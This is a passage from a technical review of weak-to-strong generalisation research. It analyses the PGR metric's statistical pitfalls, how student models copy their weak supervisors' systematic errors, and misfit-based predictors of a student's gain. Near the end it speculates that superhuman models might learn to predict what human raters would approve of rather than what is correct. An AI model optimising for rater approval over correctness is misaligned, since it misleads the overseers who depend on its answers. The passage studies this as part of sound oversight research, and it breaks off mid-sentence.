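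The gap can also be small because a task is too hard. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024), two of the strong ceilings on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were only 7.4% and 12.6%, so even a supervisor that got every problem wrong would have left a gap no wider than that. On two other datasets, one supervisor beat the strong ceiling, and Guo and Yang call PGR invalid there. The denominator is then negative, so better students get lower scores. With a supervisor at 90% and a ceiling at 88%, a student at 92% has a PGR of −1, while a student at 86% has a PGR of 2.

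### PGRs above 1

With perfect elicitation, the model would perform the task as well as it can. No student can do better than that, but a student can beat the strong ceiling, which is the model's score from just one way of training it on correct labels. A PGR above 1 therefore means that the scores are noisy or that the ceiling underestimates what the model can do.

In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, the Llama supervisor scored 74.8% on GSM8K, the ceiling 80.36% and the best student 81.5%, for a PGR of 1.2. The student beat the ceiling by 15 questions out of 1,319. The standard error of its PGR is about 0.19 from sampling alone, so the result is only about one standard error above 1. The student was also the best of several trained with different filtering thresholds, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

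The student and the ceiling model also differed in their training procedure, not just in the source of their labels. The supervisor wrote ten worked answers to each question, and the researchers kept the questions on which it was most consistent. After training on those, the student answered the discarded questions, and the researchers used its most consistent answers in a second round of training. The ceiling model simply trained on the correct answers. If a better way of using correct answers had raised the ceiling to 83%, the same student would have had a PGR of 0.82.

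The researchers also checked their results on the harder MATH set by scoring the same DeepSeek models on 500 problems and then on 5,000. With 500 problems, one more correct answer raised PGR by 2.4 percentage points. Seven of the 13 students had a PGR above 1 on the small test, but only three did on the large one. One student's PGR fell from 1.20 to 0.99, and another's fell from 1.00 to 0.76.

The researchers attribute the lower PGRs to the supervisor's lower score on the full test, but for the student that began at 1.20, that change alone would have reduced PGR only to about 1.16. Most of the drop came from a lower student score and a higher ceiling. The ceiling is in the denominator of every student's PGR, so a ceiling that is low by chance raises all of them. Seven PGRs above 1 on the same 500 problems are therefore much weaker evidence than seven independent results.

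### When PGR and accuracy disagree

Even without noise, PGR and accuracy can rank students differently, as they did in the image experiment by Burns and colleagues. The AlexNet supervisor classified 56.6% of the images correctly, and the two students used a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT).

| Student | Student's accuracy | Strong ceiling | Gain over AlexNet | Shortfall from ceiling | PGR |
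|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 points | 3.0 points | 57.8% |
| ViT | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 points | 10.7 points | 41.5% |

The test set had 10,000 images, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the reversal. The ViT is the better choice for someone who wants the best available classifier, but it gives more cause for concern than the ResNet about how much of a model's ability the weak labels failed to bring out.

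If PGR falls as student models get larger, the larger students may be performing worse, or they may be improving more slowly than their ceilings. An overseer deciding whether to use the larger model needs to know which is happening, and only the raw scores can show that.

### Choices that change the result

The choice of ceiling can matter more than the training method. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested reward models on kinds of preference data that they had not trained on. Students trained on weak labels in the ordinary way scored 6.4 points below models trained on correct labels from the new data, but only 1.2 points below models trained on correct labels from the original training data. The other 5.2 points came from the change of data, which hurt models trained on correct labels too. Researchers who calculated PGR with the higher ceiling would have attributed all 6.4 points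 to weak supervision.

Burns and colleagues faced a similar choice when they gave their reward-modelling students extra training on the text of the chats, without the raters' preferences. They gave the ceiling model the same extra training. Comparing the students with the old ceiling would have made their improvement look larger than it was.

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theory paper, adds a measure that compares the student with the same large model fine-tuned directly on the limited correct labels available, rather than with a ceiling. It divides the directly fine-tuned model's excess risk (its error beyond the unavoidable minimum) by the student's. A value below 1 means that the overseer would have done better to skip the weak supervisor and train the large model on those labels. PGR can't be used to check this, because a student with a high PGR might still do worse than the directly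 fine-tuned model.

The choice between accuracy and ROC AUC can also change PGR, in extreme cases even its sign. Accuracy depends on which items score above the cutoff for a yes, while ROC AUC depends only on how the model ranks the items. A student could rank every true item above every false one but give them all a probability above 0.5. On a balanced test, its ROC AUC would be 1 and its accuracy 50%. If the supervisor's accuracy is 70% and the ceiling's is 90%, the student's PGR is −1 by accuracy but at least 1 by ROC AUC. Real students will rarely be this extreme, but small differences between EleutherAI's PGRs, which use ROC AUC, and OpenAI's, which use accuracy, don't mean much.

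When training stops has a moderate effect on PGR. On OpenAI's language tasks, stopping at the best score on correct labels raised PGR by about 15 percentage points over training to the end. Stopping by weak labels, the legitimate method, raised it by roughly 5 points. On reward modelling, stopping by correct labels added about 5 points. Burns and colleagues caution that their best scores may be slightly too high, because evaluations are noisy and picking the highest score favours those that are high by chance.

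The way the stopping point is chosen also affects comparisons between methods. When supervisors were much weaker than their students, using correct labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop added about 15 points with plain fine-tuning but only 5 with the confidence loss. So some of the confidence loss's advantage comes from reducing the harm of training too long, and a better stopping rule might have given plain fine-tuning some of the same benefit.

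Finally, the result depends on how researchers combine the datasets. Mallen and colleagues averaged the ROC AUC scores before calculating a PGR, which gave 0.75 for their best probe. The 11 separate PGRs for that probe also have a median of 0.75, but their mean is only 0.27 because of low values on the capitals and authors datasets. OpenAI's use of the median sensibly limits the effect of such outliers, but it doesn't show how badly a method does on its worst datasets, which is what an overseer with a new task would most want to know.

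### What is left after these corrections

Measurement noise alone probably explains some of the variation in published results. It could well explain why Llama's starting PGR on GSM8K was 7% while DeepSeek's was 51%. The Llama student beat its supervisor by about five questions, and the standard error of its PGR is about 21 percentage points, so its true PGR could plausibly be anywhere from well below zero to about 50%. Differences of a few points between training methods are also weak evidence that one method is better when the performance gap is narrow and the researchers ran each method once.

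Other differences are far too large to be explained by sampling error. In Lang and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, the PGRs on SciQ and BoolQ were 42 percentage points apart, and the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling was over 20 points on both datasets. Even if each test had only 1,000 items, the standard errors of the two PGRs would be about 5 and 7 points.

The difference between language tasks and reward modelling is also too consistent to be noise in the PGR ratio. Noise would have put some reward-modelling PGRs far above 20% and others below zero, but they stayed low across many pairs of models. Differences in when training stopped don't explain it either, since the legitimate stopping rule added only about 5 points on language tasks, a small part of the difference. Reward-modelling PGR did rise to 30–40% with extra training on chat text and stopping based on correct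 labels. The low default figure therefore isn't fixed by the task, but most of the increase came from changing how the student learned, and the rest came from a stopping rule that no real overseer could use.

The opposite size trends are even harder to explain as an artefact. A larger student usually has a higher ceiling, which widens the gap and makes PGR less noisy. A rising ceiling could push PGR down for larger students, as in the image experiment, but on the language tasks PGR rose. On chess, the accuracies also support the trend, because they were nearly flat across student sizes under the smallest supervisors. The test used 5,000 puzzles, which kept the standard error of each score to about 0.7 points or less, so the larger students really were failing to use much of their extra ability.

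Therefore, the first premise of EleutherAI's argument, that much of the variation is real, still holds, but the exact size of many individual differences is much less certain.

### What researchers should report

The most useful and easiest change would be for researchers to publish the raw scores of the supervisor, student and ceiling next to every PGR. From those three scores, readers can calculate the gain, the shortfall and the PGR, and see whether the gap between supervisor and ceiling is too small for the ratio to mean anything. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* reports shortfalls in points, which makes it clear that its best method effectively tied with the ceiling on familiar data, finishing 0.11 points above it on average.

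Each PGR also needs an interval. One simple way to get it is to draw a new test set at random from the original items, allowing repeats, and rescore all three models on it. Doing this a few thousand times and taking the middle 95% of the PGRs gives an approximate interval that accounts for all three models answering the same questions. If the gap is often near zero or negative, the researchers should drop the PGR and report the difference in points.

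That interval accounts only for variation from the choice of test items. To measure training variation, researchers need to retrain the supervisor, student and ceiling models with several seeds and publish the score from each run. They should also report how they trained the ceiling model and when they stopped training each model. They should choose thresholds and other settings using data separate from the final test set.

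Papers should report the results for each dataset by name. Burns and colleagues plotted all 22 language datasets separately but replaced the names with numbers for confidentiality. Readers can see that the datasets differ, but they can't check whether the ones with poor results have anything in common.

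## Why some tasks and model pairs generalise better than others

A student trained on weak labels could learn to give correct answers or to give the answers its supervisor would give. Both rules fit most of the labels, because the supervisor is usually right. Which rule the student ends up closer to should depend on how easily it can learn each one, which suggests two explanations for why results differ between tasks. On some tasks, the supervisor's errors may follow patterns that the student picks up easily. On others, the student may know little about the right answers or have trouble using what it knows. Burns and colleagues tested both explanations, and later papers have added theory and larger experiments.

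### How students pick up their supervisor's errors

On a small training set, a rule that gives correct answers and a rule that reproduces the supervisor's labels may fit about equally well, so the student can learn whichever one its pretraining favours. But every wrong label is slight evidence against the correct rule, and this evidence accumulates as the training set grows. Plain fine-tuning on unlimited data should therefore end in perfect imitation, with a PGR of 0, if the student is flexible enough to reproduce the supervisor exactly.

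Real training sets are limited, but students still move in this direction. In the reward-modelling experiments, Burns and colleagues tracked each student's accuracy against the correct labels over one epoch (one pass through the training data). Accuracy usually rose throughout when the student was only a little larger than its supervisor, but when the student was much larger, accuracy often rose and then began to fall well before the end. The student had learned regularities in the supervisor's mistakes and was applying them to new items. This can't be ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises particular training examples, because the student had seen each example at most once. The language tasks showed the same rise and fall.

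The two models' answers on the test set also suggest that the student imitates the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor gets 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no items right. A perfect student would agree with it on exactly those 700. If the student agrees with it on 830, both models must be wrong on at least 130 of them. Burns and colleagues found that agreement under plain fine-tuning was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, on all three kinds of task and at every model size.

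The fall in accuracy during training is better evidence of copying than shared mistakes are. Both models may make the same mistakes because they find the same questions hard, but hard questions alone would not make a student worse as it trains for longer.

Larger students shared fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to fit the weak labels and were trained to the end without early stopping. This surprised the researchers. On yes-or-no tasks, part of this is arithmetic, since a student that correctly answers more of the items its supervisor got wrong must share fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, but that doesn't fully explain the result.

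Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited. They point to earlier research on knowledge distillation (training one model to reproduce another's outputs), which found that models struggle to match each other's predictions even when they have enough capacity. Perhaps a small model's mistakes follow from gaps in its knowledge and look almost arbitrary to a model without those gaps. The experiments don't test this explanation.

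The confidence loss made the student agree with the supervisor less often, mainly where the supervisor was wrong. In a few of the most successful settings, the student agreed with the correct labels more often than with the weak labels it had trained on.

### Different errors at the same accuracy

If imitation matters, two equally accurate supervisors should produce different students when one makes errors that are easier to learn. Burns and colleagues tested this with artificial supervisors, using linear classifiers trained on the internal features that a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family computes for SciQ questions. The supervisor could use only the first few features and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce any rule the supervisor had learned. The supervisor trained on 10,000 items and labelled another 13,000 for the student. The student hardly improved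 on the supervisor, and the two agreed far more often than the supervisor was right.

The researchers then replaced the supervisor's labels with new ones, made by randomly flipping correct labels to match the original accuracy. This time the student became much more accurate than its labels. If 30% of labels are wrong at random, the best prediction for any item is a 70% chance of the correct answer, and rounding gives the correct answer every time. More data therefore helps when errors are random, but when errors follow a rule the student can learn, it brings the student closer to the supervisor.

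The researchers also tested a mixture of random and systematic errors. They added random noise to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features, then trained a student that used all the features on those labels. As expected, the student's accuracy ended up close to the supervisor's accuracy before the noise was added, because the student had removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

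For a more realistic test, they again flipped just enough correct labels to match a real weak model's accuracy, but varied which items they chose. In separate sets of labels, the errors fell on random items, the longest items, the shortest items, the items about which the strong ceiling was least confident, and the items it got right most confidently. PGR varied widely between these sets. When the errors fell on the longest items, which a student can recognise by length alone, the student overfit much faster than with a real supervisor. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

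This helps make sense of the GPT-2 results from Lang and colleagues, where PGR was far higher on SciQ than on BoolQ although the supervisor was about equally accurate on both. Equally accurate labels can contain different kinds of errors, and so produce very different students. We would need a separate test to tell whether GPT-2's errors on BoolQ were easier to learn than its errors on SciQ.

In the most extreme case, Burns and colleagues ended every prompt with the supervisor's answer, in a remark such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so the student only had to repeat that answer to match the labels. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, although the confidence loss still helped on several tasks.

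A student that can imitate its supervisor does not always do so. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, show this in a simplified linear model where the student can represent the supervisor's rule perfectly and fits every weak label exactly, while the supervisor's accuracy is barely above chance. As the number of weak labels grows, the student goes from random guessing to almost perfect accuracy.

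This can hold despite the argument that unlimited data leads to imitation, because the student in this model always has more features than training examples and can fit all the labels without adopting the supervisor's rule. Its features also emphasise the correct answer more strongly than the supervisor's do. The small amount of correct signal in each weak label therefore adds up, while the errors are spread thinly over many other features. The result holds only in the limit of very large datasets and for idealised, normally distributed data. Still, it suggests that a student able to imitate its supervisor will not necessarily fail, and that the outcome also depends on how prominent the correct answer is in the student's features.

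### Mismatched data and shared weaknesses

Some of a supervisor's errors come from its training data. If most photographs of cows show them on grass, a classifier may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow and then misclassify a cow on sand. The link between grass and cows is called a spurious correlation, and the cows on sand are called the minority group. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study how weak-to-strong generalisation depends on the minority group's share of the supervisor's training data ($\eta_\ell$), the student's training data ($\eta_u$) and the test data ($\eta_t$).

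Their theory covers linear regression. The formula is simplest when the student has plenty of weak labels and the two models represent the background in unrelated ways. The supervisor's expected error minus the student's is then proportional to

$$(p_T - 1) + \big[(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2 - (\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2\big]\,D$$

Here $p_T - 1$ is the number of background features that the supervisor mixes into its judgements, and $D$ measures how far apart the two groups are in the supervisor's representation. A positive value means the student outperforms its supervisor. If the supervisor's and student's data have the same minority share, the last squared term is zero and the student always outperforms its supervisor.

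A mismatch reduces the gain, and can remove it if the supervisor's minority share is further from the student's than from the test data's. Suppose the minority makes up 40% of the supervisor's data, 10% of the student's and 50% of the test data. The bracket is then 0.01 − 0.09, or −0.08, so the student does worse than its supervisor whenever $D > 12.5(p_T - 1)$, no matter how many weak labels it has. The supervisor's background-related errors roughly cancel out on data with the same mix as its training data, but on data with a different mix they leave a consistent bias, which the student learns.

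Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on four image datasets, using several pairs of pretrained models. Students gained more as their data became more balanced if the supervisor had also learned from balanced data. When the supervisor had learned from biased data, the students' average gain was positive on all four datasets when their data had the same bias, but it shrank as their data became more balanced. An overseer who collected balanced data for the student could therefore get a worse result if the supervisor had learned from biased data.

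They also tried retraining each student on the items it was most confident about, using a loss that better tolerates wrong labels. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and type of mismatch. When the supervisor's data were biased and the student's were balanced, the confidence filter tended to remove minority items, which brought the student's data closer to the supervisor's. That fits the theory, although the new loss also contributed to the improvement.

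The experiments used only image models and trained only a final classification layer on frozen features, so the numbers may not carry over to language models. The findings may still matter for weak-to-strong research, because the usual random split gives the supervisor and student nearly identical mixes of data, and the theory guarantees a gain under that condition. People supervising superhuman systems, however, would often be labelling tasks unlike the ones they learned from.

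Errors may also depend on the model families of the supervisor and student. In *CRITICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) gave mathematics problems to small and large models, had another language model sort the wrong answers into types of mistake, and compared how common each type was. For the Qwen family, the rank correlation between three small models combined and a 72-billion-parameter model was 0.91, where 1 means the same order of frequency and 0 means no relationship. For Llama it was 0.88. Between small models of one family and a large model of the other, it was only 0.43 to 0.46.

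If models from the same family tend to make similar mistakes, a student might find its supervisor's errors easier to learn when the two are related. All of OpenAI's language models came from one family, so this could have lowered its results. But the evidence is indirect. Wu and colleagues compared types of mistake, and two models can make the same type of mistake on different questions. They also didn't train any model on weak labels, but put critiques of the small models' mistakes into the large model's prompt. They offer shared architecture and training data only as a plausible explanation for why related models share weaknesses.

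Weaknesses shared by the supervisor and student need not lower PGR, because the same mistakes may also limit the strong ceiling. EleutherAI's results show that students don't need a supervisor from the same model family, but the team had no same-family pair for comparison. A direct test would be to train students of roughly equal ability from two families on the same supervisor's labels.

### What the student already knows

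A student has to rely mostly on its own knowledge to get right what its supervisor gets wrong. Burns and colleagues suggest that weak-to-strong training works best when the relevant concept is salient to the student, meaning that light training or a simple prompt can elicit it. A model might, for instance, contain the information needed to judge a chess position but have no simple internal feature for "best move".

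On seven language tasks, the researchers compared fine-tuning on correct labels with prompting, using either no examples or five correctly labelled ones. Most models did badly when prompted, but for the largest models, prompting with five examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks. These models seem to need very little help to use what they know, which may be why students this large did so well with weak labels.

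A linear probe gives another measure of salience. It can use only a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, so it does well when a concept is already represented in a simple form. On a subset of the language tasks, the researchers compared three ways of using correct labels:

| Use of correct labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Train a probe on the original pretrained model | 72% |
| Fine-tune the model on weak labels, then train a probe on correct labels | 78% |
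| Fine-tune the whole model on correct labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on weak labels therefore closed 60% of the accuracy gap between the probe and full fine-tuning. The 78% accuracy was well above that of the ordinary weak-to-strong students. So although the student reproduced some of the supervisor's mistakes, fine-tuning had made its internal features separate right from wrong more clearly than its answers did. An overseer without correct labels could not train the final probe, so this finding about the model is not a complete oversight method.

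In the reward-modelling experiments, Burns and colleagues deliberately tried to change salience by giving the student extra training on chat text. In this step, which they call generative fine-tuning, the student learned to predict all the replies, good and bad. Earlier work had found that a model trained on the text of online reviews developed a clear internal representation of sentiment, although nobody had labelled the reviews as positive or negative. Burns and colleagues hoped that training on chat text would do the same for the quality of replies. PGR rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even when measured against a ceiling model with the same extra training.

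This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers intervened and the result changed. But the extra training may have taught the student something new about what good replies look like, as well as making existing knowledge salient, because some of the replies came from people or stronger models. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest collecting replies only from weaker models.

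Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, varied the student's knowledge more directly. As students, they used published copies of two open models saved at different points during pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. The supervisors were one-billion-parameter models from the same families. The students predicted which of two chatbot replies was more helpful or, in a second dataset, more harmless.

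Students from early in pretraining did worse than their supervisors. Later ones improved, overtook their supervisors and then levelled off, with some fluctuation. Each task's supervisor stayed the same, so the change must have come from the student's pretraining. But early in pretraining, a model has little knowledge, and little of it is salient, or easy to draw out. The experiment therefore shows that students need enough pretraining, but not whether the improvement came from greater knowledge or greater salience.

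The researchers also trained linear probes with correct labels. Across the first 50 copies, probe accuracy accounted for 44% to 90% of the variation in student accuracy, depending on the model and dataset, and was a better predictor of it than pretraining loss. This fits the salience explanation, but I would not read too much into it, because both accuracies rise early in pretraining, which would produce some correlation anyway. The researchers also describe their students as a newly trained linear layer on a frozen model, which is very similar to a probe.

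Their theory combines the student's prior knowledge with its tendency to imitate the supervisor. In a simplified mathematical model, weak labels help only if pretraining has given the student a rough idea of the correct rule. Training then moves the student towards that rule until the supervisor's systematic errors stop the improvement. In simulations, students with a poor start never beat the supervisor. Students with a good start overtook it quickly, but with very long training they drifted slowly back towards its level. Improving the supervisor did not make up for pretraining that had taught the student little about the task.

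*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proves a related result for small two-layer neural networks. It assumes that pretraining has narrowed the relevant feature down to a small region of the student's representation without identifying it exactly. The weak labels then let the student find the feature, and the number of examples it needs depends on the size of that region rather than the full size of the input. This makes precise the idea that weak labels draw out knowledge the student already has. Under certain conditions, the student also keeps the features it uses for other tasks.

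However, the theorem doesn't explain how a student comes to beat its supervisor, because it guarantees only that the student finds the right feature to within a margin at least as large as the supervisor's own error. The paper also proves that a form of standard fine-tuning on the true reward can damage features for related tasks. But this fine-tuning differs from the weak-to-strong training in its inputs and in how it uses the labels, as well as in where the labels come from, so the result doesn't show that weak labels are better than correct ones. The paper's only experiments use synthetic data.

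### Language tasks, chess and chat preferences

The two explanations fit the language results well. Larger students copied fewer errors, and the largest could do many of the tasks with a short prompt. Burns and colleagues also trained models with correct labels on only the easier items, rating an item's difficulty by the smallest model that reliably got it right. Large models trained this way often did well on the full test. A weak supervisor's labels are presumably most reliable on easy items, so this ability would help a large student learn the right rule from a supervisor that fails on hard ones. These findings are well supported for OpenAI's models, but it is still a conjecture that they explain why PGR rose with student size, since no experiment changed salience or imitability separately at each size.

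The chess results are harder to explain by imitation alone. Larger chess students also agreed less with their supervisors, but their accuracy hardly rose when the supervisors were the smallest models. Chess offers many wrong moves, so a student can stop copying its supervisor's mistakes and still make different ones. A student that disagrees with its supervisor needs some other way to find the best move, and training on the weak labels may not have elicited that ability.

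The difficulty experiment had a different result on chess. The researchers trained models with correct labels on easy puzzles, those rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300 on the scale used for human players. The models improved on the test set as a whole, but on puzzles rated 2000 or above they did about as well as before fine-tuning, or slightly worse. A weak chess supervisor probably gets mainly the easy puzzles right, which could explain much of the poor weak-to-strong result on chess even if the strong model did not imitate the supervisor's errors. But this is an inference from a different experiment, and puzzle ratings measure difficulty for people, which may not match difficulty for models.

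Imitation and low salience both seem to contribute to the poor results on chat preferences. The student's accuracy fell during training when the gap between the models was large, and generative fine-tuning raised PGR substantially. We don't know how much each contributes, or why preferences are less salient than the answers to language benchmarks. Preferences may be less salient because raters combine helpfulness, accuracy, style and personal taste, so no single concept in the model matches their choices. Internet text also contains many science questions with answers, but few pairs of chatbot replies marked to show which is better.

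Burns and colleagues list the difference between the language and reward-modelling results as an open question, and later papers haven't settled it. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that preference data is not inherently unsuitable, since their later students beat their supervisors on both datasets. However, those datasets and models differ from OpenAI's, and a student can beat its supervisor and still have a low PGR.

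### Why present results may be too optimistic

Both explanations also give reasons to doubt that experiments with small and large models will predict what happens when people supervise superhuman ones. They correspond to the two differences from human supervision that Burns and colleagues point out. The first, which they call imitation saliency, is that future models will be good at predicting people's mistakes. The second, pretraining leakage, is that the benchmark tasks probably appeared in the pretraining data of today's models.

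A superhuman model that can predict its raters well might learn "what a rater would approve of" as easily as "what is correct", and the first would fit the ratings better.

If so, the trend with size could reverse. Larger students copy small models' errors less, but larger models may well predict human errors better. The experiment that put the supervisor's answer in the prompt shows how bad the result can be when imitation is trivial, but it is an extreme case, because even an excellent model of human raters would have to work out their answers rather than read them. That difference and Wu and Sahai's theory are both reasons not to treat failure as inevitable, but neither is a reason to expect human errors to be as hard to imitate as a small language model's.

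Pretraining leakage matters because the right answers may be unusually salient to a student model whose pretraining data includes examples of people doing the task well. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might instead come from reinforcement learning, or from patterns it found in data on its own. Burns and colleagues expect such knowledge to be harder to elicit.

In their image experiment, the DINO students beat AlexNet without direct exposure to the answers, so such exposure is not essential. But the categories were ordinary objects and animals that people can recognise, and photographs of the same kind of object tend to look alike, so the experiment doesn't test whether weak labels can draw out a concept that no person understands.

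Because of these two differences, a method could have a high PGR on current benchmarks but a much lower one with human supervisors and superhuman students. As one check, Burns and colleagues propose having children of about eight or nine label data for today's strongest models. The labels would contain the kind of human errors that the models have had some opportunity to learn, and adults could still check the answers.

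## Predicting generalisation without correct labels

If an overseer could measure what causes good and bad generalisation, they might not need to check any of the student's answers. The second premise of EleutherAI's argument, that the variation is hard to forecast from anything an overseer could compute without correct labels, would then be false. The overseer can use the questions, the supervisor's labels, the student's answers and often the internal activations of both models. Researchers have built several predictors from these, and some track results closely in experiments. But each one relies on an assumption about how the models or the data relate to the correct answers, which the overseer can't observe.

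### Misfit

The simplest predictor is the student's disagreement with its supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call this the misfit and prove that, under certain conditions, the student beats its supervisor by at least that much. Their theorem covers regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a yes or no, and it measures error as the average squared difference. If $W$ is the supervisor's prediction, $S$ the student's and $T$ the correct value, the result is

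$$\mathbb{E}\big[(W-T)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(S-T)^2\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\big[(S-W)^2\big]$$

The left side is the student's gain, which is the supervisor's error minus the student's error. The right side is the misfit, which we can compute without knowing $T$. If the supervisor's error is 0.40 and the misfit is 0.15, the student's error is at most 0.25.

The proof treats the student as a fixed pretrained representation with a trainable function on top, usually a single linear layer. It makes three assumptions:

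- Training finds the available function that is closest to the supervisor's predictions.
- The available functions form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also available. Linear functions meet this condition.
- The correct function $T$ is itself available, so the student could do the task perfectly if it had the right labels.

Now start at $S$ and move a small fraction $t$ of the way towards $T$. By convexity, the function at that point is available too. Its squared distance from the supervisor is

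$$\mathbb{E}\big[(S-W)^2\big] + 2t\,\mathbb{E}\big[(T-S)(S-W)\big] + t^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(T-S)^2\big]$$

This can't be smaller than the misfit, or training would have produced that function instead of $S$. For very small $t$ the last term is negligible, so the middle expectation can't be negative. At $t=1$ the expression equals the supervisor's error, which is therefore at least the misfit plus the student's error.

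Charikar and colleagues found that the gain was often almost equal to the misfit in experiments on 100 synthetic tasks and three datasets of molecular properties. They saw largely the same pattern when models scored school essays and French reviews of public services. It also held on synthetic tasks when they added a nonlinear step that made the set of functions non-convex, a case the theorem doesn't cover. In all these experiments, only the top layer was trainable.

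The misfit has to be measured on new items because a student can fit its training labels and still generalise well, as in Wu and Sahai's model. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a simple example in which the supervisor's error is 0.40 and the student's is 0.16, even though the student reproduces nearly every weak label in training. The misfit is close to zero on the training items but works out at 0.24 on new items, which equals the student's gain over its supervisor. In a small experiment in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student with 75 weakly labelled examples fitted all of them and did no better than its supervisor, while a student with 2,000 outperformed its supervisor in what the paper calls benign overfitting. Agreement with the training labels would not have shown which student was better.

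### When the student cannot represent the task

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the correct function is available to the student. Charikar and colleagues show that if the best available function has an error of $\varepsilon$, the inequality holds only up to an extra term that grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which can be large even when $\varepsilon$ is small. In the example above, with a supervisor error of 0.40 and a misfit of 0.15, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 adds about 0.15 to the bound on the student's error, even if we leave out one of the terms in their proof, and this cancels the guaranteed gain. This is a worst case, but an overseer cannot measure $\varepsilon$ without correct labels.

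Charikar and colleagues also reversed the experiment, giving the supervisor the better representation and the student the worse one. The supervisor's labels were then nearly correct, so most disagreements were the student's mistakes, and the misfit equalled the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. The same misfit can therefore mean that the student is better or worse than its supervisor, depending on which represents the task better.

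The larger model doesn't always have the better representation. Cutting the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each left the eight-layer model with a worse representation than the two-layer one, and the plot again looked like the one from the reversed experiment. A large language model has seen far more data, but it may still have a poor representation of a particular task.

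Charikar and colleagues suggest using their result to choose among students trained by different supervisors. An overseer could train a student on each supervisor's labels, subtract the student's misfit from that supervisor's error, and keep the student with the lowest value. They tested this on the molecular datasets with eight supervisors of different sizes. The table compares the estimate with the actual results, using averages over three ways of splitting the data. The rank correlations are calculated from their published averages.

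| Dataset | Lowest estimated error | Actual error of that student | Lowest actual error of any student | Rank correlation between estimated and actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| ESOL | −0.89 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| FreeSolv | −0.16 | 5.00 | 3.84 | 0.57 |

The rule chose the best student on two of the three datasets and the fourth best on FreeSolv, but it predicted the actual error badly. Two of the estimates in the table are negative, which is impossible for a squared error, and on Lipop all eight students had a higher actual error than the supposed maximum. The extra error terms in the theorem are evidently too large to ignore here.

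The rule also requires the supervisor's true error, which can't be measured without correct labels. Ranking students by misfit alone would avoid this but could favour a bad supervisor. For example, one supervisor might have an error of 0.4 and a misfit of 0.1, and another an error of 0.8 and a misfit of 0.3. The second supervisor's student gains more, but its error could be as high as 0.5, while the first's is at most 0.3.

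### Misfit in yes-or-no tasks

Most weak-to-strong experiments use classification, where disagreement is harder to interpret. Suppose a supervisor gets 70% of yes-or-no items right and its student disagrees with it on 20%. Exactly one of them is right on each of those disputed items. The student's accuracy is 80% if it is right on three quarters of them and 60% if it is right on only one quarter, but the overseer sees 20% disagreement in both cases.

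Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a similar result for the loss usually used to train classifiers. The student's error can be higher or lower than the supervisor's, but by at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between the two models. Disagreement therefore limits how much better or worse than its supervisor the student can be, but doesn't determine which it will be. The paper also extends the result of Charikar and colleagues to another measure of error in regression, under an added assumption about the models' confidence.

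The limit is still useful because it needs few assumptions. In a yes-or-no task, a student that disagrees with its supervisor on 3% of new items can be at most 3 percentage points more accurate, whatever the right answers are. An overseer who sees such close agreement knows that the training has produced little or no improvement over the supervisor. High disagreement is harder to interpret, because the student may have corrected its supervisor's mistakes or learned the task badly.

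### Representation overlap

Xue and colleagues predict the student's performance from the internal representations of both the student and the supervisor. They propose that a model generalises mainly through its principal features, the large and stable patterns in its representation. A student falls short of its ceiling when the task depends on something that the student's principal features capture but the supervisor's miss.

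Suppose the correct score for an essay depends on its vocabulary and the quality of its argument, but the supervisor's features capture only vocabulary. The supervisor's labels then contain no information about the argument. A student whose features capture both could learn to score the argument from correct labels but not from the weak ones, so it ends up below its ceiling. If the student's features don't capture the argument either, the missing information makes no difference, because the student couldn't have used it.

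To turn this into a number, Xue and colleagues define a matrix for each model:

$$P = \tfrac{1}{n}K\left(\tfrac{1}{n}K + \beta I\right)^{-1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of items, and each entry of $K$ measures how similar two items are in the model's principal features. $\beta$ is the strength of regularisation, which limits how much the model relies on faint patterns. Multiplying a list of labels by $P$ keeps roughly the part the model can learn. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a pattern of strength 0.9 in $\tfrac{1}{n}K$ keeps 90% of its size, while one of strength 0.01 keeps only 9%.

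If $P_w$ is the supervisor's matrix and $P_s$ the student's, then $(I-P_w)$ picks out what the supervisor misses, and $P_s(I-P_w)$ picks out the part of this that the student could have learned. Under the paper's assumptions, the average squared difference between the predictions of the student and the ceiling is approximately

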